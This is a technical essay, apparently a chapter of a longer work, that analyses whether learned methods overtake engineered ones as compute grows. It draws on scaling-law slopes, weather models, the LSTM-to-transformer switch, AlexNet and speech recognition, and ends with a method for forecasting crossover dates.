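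Human knowledge enters weather models through their training data even more clearly than it does the language models Rogers discussed, because scientists wrote the equations that fill the gaps between observations. Wessel and colleagues note that the first models to forecast directly from observations are now emerging. If they match the earlier models, they will show that a learned method can work without a physical model to prepare its inputs.

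### The cost of training and running

A learned model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physical model needs a supercomputer. ECMWF (2025) put the energy saving per forecast at about a factor of 1,000 when it launched the AIFS. Part of that saving comes from the AIFS's coarser grid. By the eightfold rule, a physical model with 31 km boxes would use about a fortieth as much energy as one with 9 km boxes. If ECMWF's comparison is with the IFS at its full resolution, the AIFS would still use about 25 times less energy than the 31 km physical model, which would also be less accurate than the IFS.

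The factor of 1,000 leaves out training and producing the reanalysis. But the energy used for training can be spread over many forecasts. Suppose training used as much energy as 10,000 runs of the physical model. A centre that replaced 100 of those runs a day, enough for two 50-member ensembles, would save that much energy in about 100 days. ECMWF runs both systems, however, so for now the learned one adds to its energy use.

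### Whether the curves crossed

The two methods' curves clearly cross when plotted against time. Learned models were far behind in 2020 and ahead on many standard measures by 2023. The pattern is less clear on the other axes.

More training data can't explain the reversal. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were trained on weather from between 1979 and 2017, all of which had already happened when Schultz and colleagues wrote their assessment. Doubling four decades of data would also take another four decades.

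The compute used for each forecast doesn't fit Chung's figure either. The AIFS has less structure than the IFS but is ahead with far less compute per forecast, because most of its computation happens in training. Its lead is modest when converted into computing power. On the US line, reducing a 3.0°F error by 5 to 15 per cent would take 3 to 22 times the computing power, or roughly three to eight years of growth at NOAA's historical rate. The conversion is rough because the line comes from a different agency and uses a different measure of error.

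The crossing model could still be right if error is plotted against training compute. GraphCast uses about 30 times as many grid points as Durran's model, and training on more points normally takes much more computation, but the network design also changed. None of these comparisons plots the learned models' error against training compute, so we can't tell from them how much the older design would have improved with more compute, or how much compute the newer designs needed to overtake the physical model.

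### The assessment of 2021

Schultz and colleagues published their paper in February 2021, about two years before the learned models matched the numerical ones. They thought it "not inconceivable" that numerical models would one day become obsolete, but said this would take several fundamental breakthroughs. They said nobody could yet tell whether deep learning would replace most current systems.

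They asked whether networks could replace the whole process, from raw observations to finished forecasts, including data assimilation. That was a more ambitious change than the one that followed, and their caution about it still looks reasonable. But they also expected deep learning to be better suited to replacing the whole process than to replacing only the numerical model, with its grid. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather succeeded by replacing only the model, keeping the grid and leaving data assimilation to the physical system.

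Schultz and colleagues also expected success to depend on building physical constraints into the networks. Zhang and colleagues note that the models they tested enforce no such constraints. But the prediction had some merit, since ECMWF later found that adding physical constraints to the AIFS substantially improved its forecasts of rain and snow.

They were right that extremes would be difficult, noting that a decade of data from any one place in Germany would give a network fewer than ten episodes of very heavy rain to learn from. They also warned about the forecaster's dilemma five years before it became central to the dispute over record-breaking weather. They were right that networks had a long way to go in estimating uncertainty, although ECMWF was running a learned ensemble operationally less than four and a half years later.

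Their evidence came mostly from small networks and short forecasts. Those results accurately described the learned models of 2020 but gave little indication of what larger networks with new designs would do with the same historical data.

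## Whether learned methods have steeper slopes or only better offsets

The learned weather models improved through new designs and larger training runs at the same time. A new design can lower a method's curve, make it steeper, or both. In the worked example with two power laws, the curves cross at 100,000 units of compute. Halving the learned method's offset from 10 to 5 moves the crossing to 3,125 units, while raising its slope from 0.3 to 0.4 instead moves it to about 2,150.

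If the slopes and floors were equal, the curves would be parallel and more compute would never let the learned method catch up. Halving its offset would still leave it with five times the engineered method's avoidable error, and the ranking would stay the same until somebody changed one of the methods again.

### Designs that lower the curve without tilting it

Hestness and colleagues found almost the same slope for two language-model designs. They also compared two speech recognizers with very different internal structures, and both had a slope of about 0.299. They then tested a better training procedure, Adam, which is an optimizer (a rule for adjusting a network's weights) that adapts the step size for each weight. It gave a slope of 0.0954, against 0.0936 for stochastic gradient descent. They wrote that they had yet to find anything that affects the slope, and suggested that researchers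 could therefore compare designs on small datasets, provided these were large enough for the power law to apply.

These slopes are measured against data, and methods with equal slopes against data can have unequal slopes against compute. If the best model size grows as n^g, where n is the number of examples, then compute (parameters times examples) grows as n^(1+g). A slope of b against data therefore becomes b/(1+g) against compute. For the models in the optimizer test, g was 0.92 with Adam and 0.78 with stochastic gradient descent, which gives slopes against compute of about 0.050 for Adam and 0.053 for stochastic gradient descent. Adam's slope is slightly steeper against data but slightly shallower against compute.

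Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, compared three designs for translating English into German, each with about 300 million parameters. One was an encoder-decoder transformer, one a decoder-only transformer, and one a hybrid that replaced the transformer's decoder with an LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one piece at a time and keeps what it needs in a memory of fixed size. They trained each design on up to 512 million sentence pairs and fitted the formula

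L = α·(1/D + c)^p

where L is the loss, D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, and c reflects the limited size of the model. When data are scarce, 1/D is much larger than c and the loss falls with slope p. A single slope of 0.285 fitted all three designs well.

When two designs share a slope and data are scarce, the worse design needs a fixed multiple, (α₁/α₂)^(1/p), of the better one's data to reach the same loss. The hybrid's α was 2.011 and the decoder-only model's was 1.817, so the hybrid needs about 43 per cent more data whatever the target loss. If the slopes differed, that percentage would change with the target loss.

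With the published coefficients, two of these curves nevertheless cross, near 9.5 million sentence pairs. The decoder-only model has the lower loss at one million pairs, 1.87 against 2.00, but by 512 million the encoder-decoder has the lower loss, 0.88 against 0.97. The decoder-only model has the larger c and therefore the higher floor at this model size. A larger decoder-only model would have a lower floor, so the crossing may reflect the model sizes the researchers chose. Still, the crossing is the reverse of the one in Chung's figure, because the encoder-decoder, which Chung considers the more structured design, overtakes the decoder-only model as the data grows.

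The shared slope is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Bansal and colleagues imposed one slope on all three designs and found that it fitted, which doesn't prove that the slopes are equal. *Coupled Scaling* (2026), a survey and framework for such results, describes a similar difficulty in a recent comparison of optimizers. In that comparison, separate fits were too unstable to trust and a shared slope extrapolated better, but there was still no independent evidence that the slopes were equal. Bansal and colleagues also warn that their finding may not hold for very different designs.

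Changing the data did alter the slope, which fell from 0.271 to 0.198 when machine translations of the German sentences replaced the human-written English ones. At the lower slope, halving the loss while data are scarce takes about 33 times as much data, rather than 13 times. Using a larger model to produce the translations lowered the curve but did not change its slope.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue on theoretical grounds that generic mechanisms fix the slopes of today's large language models. In their account, loss falls with the inverse cube root of training time and in inverse proportion to the network's width and depth, largely regardless of the data and the details of the design, which affect the offsets. Liu and Gore allow that a different kind of network might have better slopes, so their argument doesn't settle how transformers compare with other designs.

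Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found that the optimizer changed the slope in random-feature regression, a simplified model of a neural network in which training adjusts only the final layer. On data with statistics resembling those of language, the slope against model size was 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with the full natural gradient, a more elaborate method. They leave open whether anything similar happens in large language models, and they cite recent evidence that the advantage may shrink with scale.

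### LSTMs and transformers on the same text

The best evidence that a new design can steepen the curve comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, revised 2026), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, including Neil Thompson, compared LSTMs with the transformers that replaced them in language modelling. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web text, using 40 word pieces per parameter. For each design, they tried eight learning rates (the size of the training steps) at 11 model sizes and used the results to set the rate for every model.

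At each level of compute, they kept the lowest loss that any model of that design reached. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from these losses and fitted a power law to the points from 10^16 operations upward. The floor came from fits to their own curves and lies within the range of 1.68 to 2.01 that other researchers found for similar text.

| Design | Slope | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
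| Transformer with early components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. Slopes often depend heavily on the assumed floor, but Gundlach and colleagues report that reasonable changes to the floor had relatively little effect on their slopes.

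The early transformer differs from the modern one in its activation function, normalization of signals between layers, representation of word order, and learning rate schedule. Restoring the older versions of all four hardly changed the slope. At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the newer versions together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. Tests of one component at a time had suggested a factor of 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues explain the difference by comparing the network to a modern car with a Model T engine. The engine might do worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates that part's importance.

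This comparison supports the idea that slopes can differ, but it doesn't show one method overtaking the other. The modern transformer was ahead of the LSTM throughout the fitted range, and its steeper slope widened the lead. According to the formula for the crossing point, the two curves meet at about 10^13 operations, a thousand times below the smallest budget in the fit. Gundlach and colleagues cite a similar difference in slope in acoustic modelling, where Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs.

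### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute

When slopes differ, no single number describes how much better one method is. Let the old method use compute C and the new one C/f, where f is the compute-equivalent gain. With the floor subtracted, equal performance means

a_old·C^(−b_old) = a_new·(C/f)^(−b_new)

and solving for f gives

f(C) = (a_old/a_new)^(1/b_new) · C^(1 − b_old/b_new).

For the LSTM and the modern transformer, the exponent of C is about 0.28, so the gain almost doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate the curves to the compute used by leading models in 2017 and estimate a gain of about 77 at that scale.

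A gain that grows with compute also makes the measured rate of progress depend on the method used as a reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, which activate only part of the network for each word piece. Each year someone trains a new one with more compute but changes nothing else. The gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, so progress looks exponential even though the design stays the same. The gain over ordinary transformers, which have the same slope in this example, stays at a factor of 2.

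Likewise, a learned method could appear to become more efficient each year relative to an engineered method with a shallower curve, even if the learned method's developers were only buying more compute.

Historical records may not show whether new methods lowered the curves or steepened them. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted curves to 231 published models and estimated that better methods halved the compute needed about every eight months. Their preferred formula, which gives every design the same slopes, explains about 91 per cent of the variation in held-out results. Versions with different or changing slopes explain 88 to 91 per cent, so the fits are too close for their data to settle the question.

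A gain can also vary with compute when the network's architecture stays the same. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most extra compute to train larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the Chinchilla model, found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Assuming the later rule is correct, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the earlier one wastes. By their formula, the gain from switching to the later rule is about 2.6 at 10^16 operations, almost nothing at 10^19, and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. At very large amounts of compute, the loss above the floor falls with a slope approaching 0.076 under the earlier rule and 0.154 under the later one. Scaling a good method in the wrong proportions can therefore make its curve look much too shallow.

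### Doubts about the LSTM's slope

LSTMs might have a steeper curve if researchers knew how to scale them as well as they now scale transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope. As a precedent, they cite stochastic gradient descent, which long seemed inherently worse than Adam for transformers until better settings nearly removed the difference. Viering and Loog note that power laws appear only after careful tuning at each sample size. In Sennrich and Zhang's translation experiment, tuning removed nearly two-thirds of the neural system's advantage in slope.

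Some features of the experiment may have held the LSTM back. Its training sent corrections back through only 32 word pieces at a time, while the transformer could learn from links across all 128 in a sequence. The largest LSTM also had little more than one million parameters for processing text, compared with about 16 million in the largest transformer. Both designs store a list of numbers for each of 50,257 word pieces, and these lists take up about 19.3 million of that LSTM's 20.5 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues did try LSTMs with a second layer, but these performed worse at every size and had a shallower slope.

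The two headline gains also rely partly on the fitted lines. At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, individual training curves give a gain of 5.9 instead of 7.9. The gain of 29, at 2.5 above the floor, is harder to check because it appears to depend on extending the LSTM's curve past its largest run. Training normally takes about six operations per parameter for each word piece, which puts that run at about 10^17 operations, while the fitted line reaches 2.5 only at about 8 × 10^17.

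Extending the curves to 2023 takes them roughly 100,000 times beyond the largest runs, so small errors in slope can greatly change the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM by then, including improvements other than the switch to transformers. If the difference in slope were 25 per cent smaller or larger and the curves still matched the measurements at 10^16 operations, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The experiment is reasonable evidence that transformers improved faster than these LSTMs over the range tested, but weak evidence for any particular gain at modern scale.

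### Is a method with less structure steeper?

Chung's figure is right only if methods with less structure gain more from compute. The switch from LSTMs to transformers fits this. A transformer can connect any two pieces of text directly, while an LSTM has to pass everything through a fixed-size memory. The transformer builds in fewer assumptions about how text works, and it had the steeper slope.

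In vision, the usual example is the Vision Transformer of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, which overtook convolutional networks on very large image collections. Smith and colleagues disputed that this holds generally, reporting in 2023 that convolutional networks match vision transformers when both get comparable training compute. If so, the reversal may have depended more on how well researchers had scaled each design than on a lasting difference in slope.

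*Scaling MLPs* (2023) tests a network with even less structure, the multilayer perceptron, in which every input connects to every unit of the next layer. Nothing in its design indicates which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn equally well if the pixels of every image were shuffled in the same way. With enough scale, these networks performed surprisingly well on other image tasks, which suggests that a network can learn much of what convolution builds in. This doesn't show that they have a steeper slope or that they overtake convolutional networks. As the compute budget grew, the best way to use it also favoured extra training examples more than it had for other designs, as we would expect if the network has to learn from data what designers built into the others.

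### Symmetry built into the network

Symmetry is a more direct test, because designers can vary how much of it they build in. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks on a single pass through 34 million molecules to predict each molecule's energy and the force on each atom. One network had to learn the effect of rotating a molecule from the data, and three had it built in to different degrees. The losses in the table come from their fitted curves.

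| Network | Built-in treatment of rotation | Slope against compute | Loss at 10^15 operations | Loss at 10^17 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | None | 0.142 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| EGNN | Directions as vectors | 0.173 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities | 0.403 | 0.70 | 0.11 |

The network with the most elaborate built-in symmetry, eSEN, has the steepest slope, nearly three times that of the unconstrained network. This is the opposite of what Chung's figure predicts. eSEN also starts behind the simpler GemNet-OC and passes it at about 1.2 × 10^16 operations, whereas in Chung's figure the simpler method passes the more engineered one. Symmetric networks often use graphics processors less efficiently, but the slopes followed the same order when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh plotted loss against hours of processor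 time.

The four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for instance, considers four atoms at a time. But when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh varied only the level of geometric detail within eSEN, more detail again gave a steeper slope.

They then tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry instead of building it in, by adding a penalty for wrong predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule. Training then took six times as much compute, and the slope against compute did not change. In another test, they trained on only 1 per cent of the data, 100 times over. Random rotations stopped the unconstrained network from memorizing its examples and restored its original slope of about 0.14, but eSEN's lead kept growing.

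Ngo and Ravanbakhsh assumed a floor close to zero. A separate fit that allowed a floor also put it near zero for all four networks, though *Coupled Scaling* lists different floors for different designs as an untested possibility. A bigger concern is that a stronger general-purpose design might have had a steeper curve than the unconstrained network they tested. Standard transformers were too unstable on this task, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a simple network that passes messages between nearby atoms, and it got worse when they made it deeper.

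*Does equivariance matter at scale?* compares a transformer with built-in symmetry to a stronger baseline, a standard transformer. The networks predicted how solid objects move and collide, with training budgets from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. The slopes against compute were 0.268 (95 per cent interval 0.213 to 0.284) for the standard transformer and 0.236 (0.212 to 0.267) for the symmetric one, so the intervals overlap. The symmetric transformer's loss was about half that of the standard one across the range. On this task, built-in symmetry improved the offset and had no clear effect on the slope.

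If both slopes held beyond the tested range, the standard transformer would catch up at about 10^27 operations, 100 million times the largest budget tested. The intervals around the slopes are wide enough that it might never catch up. Until then, it would need about 13 times the compute to halve its loss and match the symmetric transformer. Some of the symmetric transformer's advantage may disappear in practice, because its code was among the less efficient, and training times differed by up to a factor of ten between models with the same nominal compute.

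The two transformers have nearly equal compute slopes, even though their slopes for model size and training data differ widely. If loss falls with slope α as the model grows and β as the training data grow, the best division of a compute budget gives a slope of αβ/(α+β). The standard transformer had α = 0.909 and β = 0.379, while the symmetric one had α = 0.348 and β = 0.734. The symmetric model's larger gains from extra data nearly made up for its smaller gains from extra size. In the force-field study, symmetry steepened both the size and data curves, so it steepened the compute curve too.

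An exact symmetry rules out only wrong answers, whereas the LSTM's fixed-size memory may lose information that the network needs. So whether a design's structure is correct matters more than how much structure it has, but Chung's drawing has no axis for correctness.

### From network designs to engineered methods

All of these experiments compare learned methods with each other, so they are only indirect evidence about engineered ones. Even the less structured network sometimes contained engineered knowledge. In the collision experiments, both transformers had to move each object as a rigid whole, a rule that substantially improved predictions in early tests. Removing this rule might have changed the standard transformer's slope.

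The force-field experiment also can't show a learned method becoming more accurate than the engineered one it imitates. Its training and test answers come from quantum-mechanical calculations, so any departure from them counts as error. A network can produce answers much faster than the calculations, but to test whether it can also be more accurate, researchers would have to score both against laboratory measurements.

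Learned methods have no single slope to compare with an engineered rival's. In these experiments, their slopes range from 0.142 to 0.403 on the same molecules. An engineered method with a slope of 0.2 and the same floor would eventually lose to GemNet-OC or eSEN but beat the unconstrained network and EGNN, whatever their offsets.

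## How much of past crossovers came from compute and how much from new methods

By the time a learned method overtakes an engineered one, its developers have usually improved the method, collected more data and bought faster computers. Researchers can separate these effects by running the old learned method with the new compute and data, running the new method with the old compute and data, and comparing both results with the engineered system of the time. Fichte and colleagues did the first two steps for SAT solvers, and Hippke's chess matches were a similar test.

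### An invented example

Suppose an engineered system labels 25 per cent of images wrongly, and researchers test a learned method in four combinations. All the numbers are invented.

| | Old compute | New compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40% wrong | 30% wrong |
| New method | 36% wrong | 16% wrong |

The error falls by 24 points. If we change the compute first, compute accounts for 10 points and the new method for 14. If we change the method first, the method accounts for 4 points and compute for 20. Compute's share is therefore 42 or 83 per cent, depending on the order, and neither figure is more correct. Ten of the 24 points appear only when both change, and the learned method passes the engineered system only in that case.

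Some researchers use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every possible order of making the changes. Here it gives compute 15 points and the method 9. This is a reasonable convention, but the split doesn't show that neither change was enough alone.

With power laws and no floor, the order matters only if the new method changes the slope. If it steepens the slope from b₁ to b₂, multiplying the compute by k cuts the error by an extra factor of k^(b₂ − b₁), which requires both changes. With slopes of 0.2 and 0.3 and a thousand times the compute, that factor is about two.

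### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training took three days on a workstation. Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network in 2022 and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds, using similar images because he couldn't get the originals. He then added modern techniques and more data in separate steps, which gives a version of the table above with real results, measured in mistakes on 2,007 test digits.

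| Training images | Method of 1989 | With modern techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 | 82 | 32 |
| 50,000 | 54 | 24 |

The modern techniques included a different loss function, a newer optimizer and training on slightly shifted copies of the images. Karpathy also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorization. Adding these techniques before the extra data removes 50 of the 58 avoidable mistakes, and adding them afterward removes 30, so they account for at least half of the improvement in either order.

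Training on the extra data also took more compute. Karpathy's run with the old method made 100 passes through the 50,000 images, which used about 30 times the training compute of the original run and would have taken the 1989 workstation three months. With the modern techniques and the original amount of data, training would have taken the same workstation less than two weeks. Researchers in 1989 therefore had enough compute to use these techniques but had not yet developed them. Faster computers may have helped people develop them, since Karpathy could train the original network nearly 3,000 times in the time one run took in 1989.

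His exercise leaves out the growth in network size, the biggest change since 1989. He kept the network at about 10,000 parameters and concluded that further large gains would need a bigger network and therefore a bigger computer. The exercise also includes no engineered digit reader, so we can't tell from it which change would have produced a crossover.

### Plain networks on graphics cards

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tried an old method with much more compute. They used networks without convolution and trained them with ordinary backpropagation, the standard way since the 1980s to work out how to adjust each weight. Their largest network, with 12 million weights, made 35 mistakes on the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, a benchmark with 60,000 training digits. The best earlier results, from more complex convolutional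 methods, were 39 and 40 mistakes. A difference of four mistakes could easily be chance, but the plain network had at least caught up with those methods.

Training took 114.5 hours on a graphics processing unit (GPU), which ran the main calculations about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Without the GPU, it would have taken about six months. It would have taken about ten years on the processors of the 1990s, which Cireşan and colleagues say were at least 20 times slower still. They conclude that progress in hardware may be more important than in algorithms, although they expect methods that combine the two to prevail.

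Compute was one new ingredient, and altered training images were another. The researchers stretched, rotated and distorted the digits before every pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. People designed these distortions. Some imitate the wobble of hand muscles, and the digits 1 and 7 get smaller rotations because they look alike. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) report in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* that the best published result for a plain network without altered images or other aids was 160 mistakes. The distortions kept a large network from memorizing its examples, and the graphics card made it practical to train on a nearly endless supply of distorted images. All the leading rivals were learned methods too, so this case shows only that compute can make up for a simpler network design.

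### Image recognition in 2012

AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 16.4 per cent of images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best entry without a convolutional network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) attributes the revival of convolutional networks to much larger labelled datasets, fast GPU programs and better ways to prevent memorization, such as dropout.

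To test how much data mattered, they trained a similar network on Caltech-101, an older collection of pictures of 101 kinds of object. Hinton and colleagues tested dropout on data from the 2010 ImageNet competition. The table compares the networks' first guesses with the best rival results, which came from systems with hand-designed features.

| Training of the network | Network's error | Best rival's error |
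|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 only, 30 images of each kind | 53.5% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet first, then Caltech-101 | 13.5% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet 2010, without dropout | 48.6% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet 2010, with dropout | 42.4% | 45.7% |

With only about 3,000 training images, the new method lost by 38 percentage points. Zeiler and Fergus hadn't redesigned the network for so little data, and Sennrich and Zhang's translation experiments suggest that doing so might have helped. Still, a gap that wide is strong evidence that the network needed a dataset on the scale of ImageNet. After training on ImageNet, it needed very little further data. On the related Caltech-256 collection, it beat a leading rival using six images of each kind, where the rival had used 60.

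The ImageNet images alone didn't put networks ahead, because the engineered systems could learn from the same images. On the 2010 data, the network beat the engineered systems only with dropout. Comparing the network with and without dropout doesn't fully isolate dropout's effect, though. Hinton and colleagues left two large layers out of the version without dropout because those layers caused serious overfitting there, and they had chosen their designs by how well they worked with dropout.

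Even without dropout, more compute might have brought AlexNet almost level with the engineered system. Averaging the predictions of five AlexNets, rather than using one, lowered the first-guess error on the 2012 data from 40.7 to 38.1 per cent. A similar gain on the 2010 data would have lowered the error without dropout to about 46.0 per cent. Training five networks without dropout would have taken ten days on one GPU, compared with four days for the single network with dropout.

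Thompson and colleagues, in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, report that GPUs were at first 5 to 15 times as fast as ordinary processors, and more than 35 times as fast by 2012. The four-day run would have taken about 140 days without a GPU and between 9 and 28 days with the earlier GPU programs. A patient team could have trained one such network on ordinary processors, but Hinton and colleagues compared many designs before choosing theirs. The GPU mattered at least as much for that search as for the final run.

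### Old parts in a large network

Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, put older components into a network much like AlexNet and trained it on slightly smaller images. The most relevant component here is the activation function, which turns each unit's input into its output. AlexNet used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. With ReLU, the network labelled 47.1 per cent of images correctly. With the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in the 1980s, the network didn't learn at all.

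How much a method contributes depends on the network it is used in, so neither the sigmoid nor batch normalization has a fixed value that we could add to a list of contributions. The sigmoid network did better than the plain ReLU network once Mishkin and colleagues added batch normalization, a 2015 technique that keeps the signals between layers in a workable range. The same technique made another network, GoogLeNet, slightly worse when they changed nothing else.

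They also found a technique whose benefit can be measured fairly clearly in compute. Lowering the learning rate linearly, instead of in sudden steps, gave 49.3 per cent accuracy after the usual amount of training and 46.6 per cent after half as much. The better schedule was therefore worth almost a doubling of training compute and required no new hardware.

Zeiler and Fergus found a much stronger interaction when they removed layers from their copy of AlexNet. The full network's five best guesses missed the correct label on 18.1 per cent of images. This error rate rose to 22.1 per cent without two of the middle layers, 22.4 per cent without the two large final layers, and 50.1 per cent without all four. Removing either pair seems to add about 4 points to the error rate if the other pair is still in place, and about 28 if it is not. A network missing one pair would still have beaten the engineered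 systems of 2012, but one missing both would have lost to them by a wide margin.

### Speech recognition

Speech recognizers went through a similar change between about 2009 and 2012. Most of them used hidden Markov models to follow the sequence of sounds and an acoustic model to score how well each short slice of audio matched each possible sound. The traditional acoustic model was a Gaussian mixture, which describes the typical measurements for a sound as a sum of bell curves. Researchers replaced it with a deep neural network and kept the rest of the system.

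Hinton and colleagues report that such networks outperformed Gaussian mixtures both on TIMIT, a benchmark of 630 people reading ten sentences each, and on more realistic tasks with large vocabularies. Both methods used the same TIMIT recordings, so a larger dataset can't explain that result. The networks were large for such a small dataset. One design had four layers of 4,000 units, with 48 million weights between those layers alone.

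The networks also relied on pretraining, in which each layer first learns to model its input without labels. This uses extra computation to make up for scarce labels. Hinton and colleagues pretrained all their TIMIT networks, so their experiments don't show how much pretraining added for speech. In the same experiments, dropout lowered the error in recognizing speech sounds from 22.7 to 19.7 per cent.

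Their results on MNIST give some idea of how pretraining and dropout interact. The best plain network made 160 mistakes. Pretraining reduced this to 118, dropout to about 110, and both together to 92. Pretraining therefore reduced mistakes by 42 without dropout but only by about 18 with it, although the networks differed in size. Pretraining later became much less important for training deep networks because units such as ReLU made them easier to train directly. It was important to the change in speech recognition, but a few years later researchers could have made the same change without it.

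The Gaussian mixture was also a learned model, and the hidden Markov model around it stayed in place, so this crossover was between two learned components in a system whose overall structure people had designed. To find out how much of the crossover came from compute, researchers would also have to give the Gaussian mixture a comparable increase in compute, and Hinton and colleagues report no such test.

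### Estimates for whole fields

Most broader estimates measure progress within deep learning after it had overtaken older methods. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained popular image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. This figure covers only progress made after AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition, so it can't be used to work out how much of that win came from compute and how much from new methods.

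The 44-fold saving allows a rough test of new methods on old hardware. Applied to the network that needed 140 days on an ordinary processor, it cuts the time to about three days. With the methods of 2019, researchers in 2012 might have beaten the engineered systems without any GPU. This estimate assumes that time falls in proportion to the number of operations, which isn't always true. Researchers also found the 2019 methods through years of experiments on GPUs.

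Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), whose study Ho and colleagues also summarise, used Shapley values to divide the gains in image classification. They attribute 25 to 70 per cent to better algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to compute and 10 to 30 per cent to data. These ranges are too wide to say whether algorithms or compute contributed more.

Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute contributed more to progress in language models than better methods did. Gundlach and colleagues express the estimate as a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, while compute grew roughly ten-million-fold. If the two simply multiply, methods account for 38 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

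Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that the 22,000 figure may be about ten times too high because compute and measured efficiency rose together. The chess regressions had the same weakness. In their own experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a tenfold gain at small scale, and less than a hundredfold gain after adding improvements from other studies.

To explain the rest, they extrapolated to larger scales. In their reconstruction, 88 per cent of the gain, measured logarithmically, comes from the two changes whose value depends on scale: the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the better division of compute between model size and data. Much of what earlier studies counted as steady progress in methods may therefore have come from growth in compute, which made a few methods more valuable.

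*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three other estimates, all of which say that the compute or cost needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Their agreement may be a coincidence, because two of them concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten, and that most of the measured progress might come from better data.

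### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026) tested that last possibility in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a language model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10^19 operations, the better text helped as much as multiplying compute by 12.0, and the better recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7.

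They regard these gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for the recipe to one for the text explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Their estimate for changing both is harder to reconcile with independence. The joint gain is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas independent gains would multiply to 44-fold. If both separate estimates start from the 2019 recipe and text, the text contributes more than the recipe in either order, accounting for 92 per cent of the joint gain on a logarithmic scale when it changes first and 52 per cent when it changes second.

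"Data" here also refers mainly to how text is selected, rather than to a larger supply of it. Most of the collections are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The makers of the newer ones put much more work into filtering, for example by training a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model. Brooks would presumably count this work as human insight. Patel and Han also report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many such improvements simply by testing them, which would take more compute.

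The result may not hold for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Patel and Han themselves think better recipes helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, because they kept training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such an improvement shows little benefit in a comparison of small models, even if a large training run would fail without it.

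## Whether the date of a crossover can be forecast

Anyone who forecasts a crossover has to work from results obtained while the learned method is still behind. The crossing model suggests a procedure:

1. Measure both methods at several levels of compute below the crossing and fit a curve to each.
2. Set the two curves equal and solve for the crossing point C*.
3. Convert compute to time. If C₀ is the compute available today and it grows by a factor g each year, it reaches C* after log(C*/C₀)/log(g) years.

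In the worked example with two power laws, the learned method starts with ten times the engineered method's error. Its slope is 0.3, the engineered method's is 0.1, and the curves cross at 100,000 units of compute. Suppose both methods have one unit today. The table shows how the crossover date changes if the learned method's slope is slightly different. It covers two rates of compute growth, tenfold every five years (Chung's rate for a fixed budget) and 4.1-fold a year (with rising budgets).

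| Learned method's slope | Crossing point (units) | Years at tenfold every five years | Years at 4.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 10,000 | 20 | 7 |
| 0.30 | 100,000 | 25 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 4.6 million | 33 | 11 |
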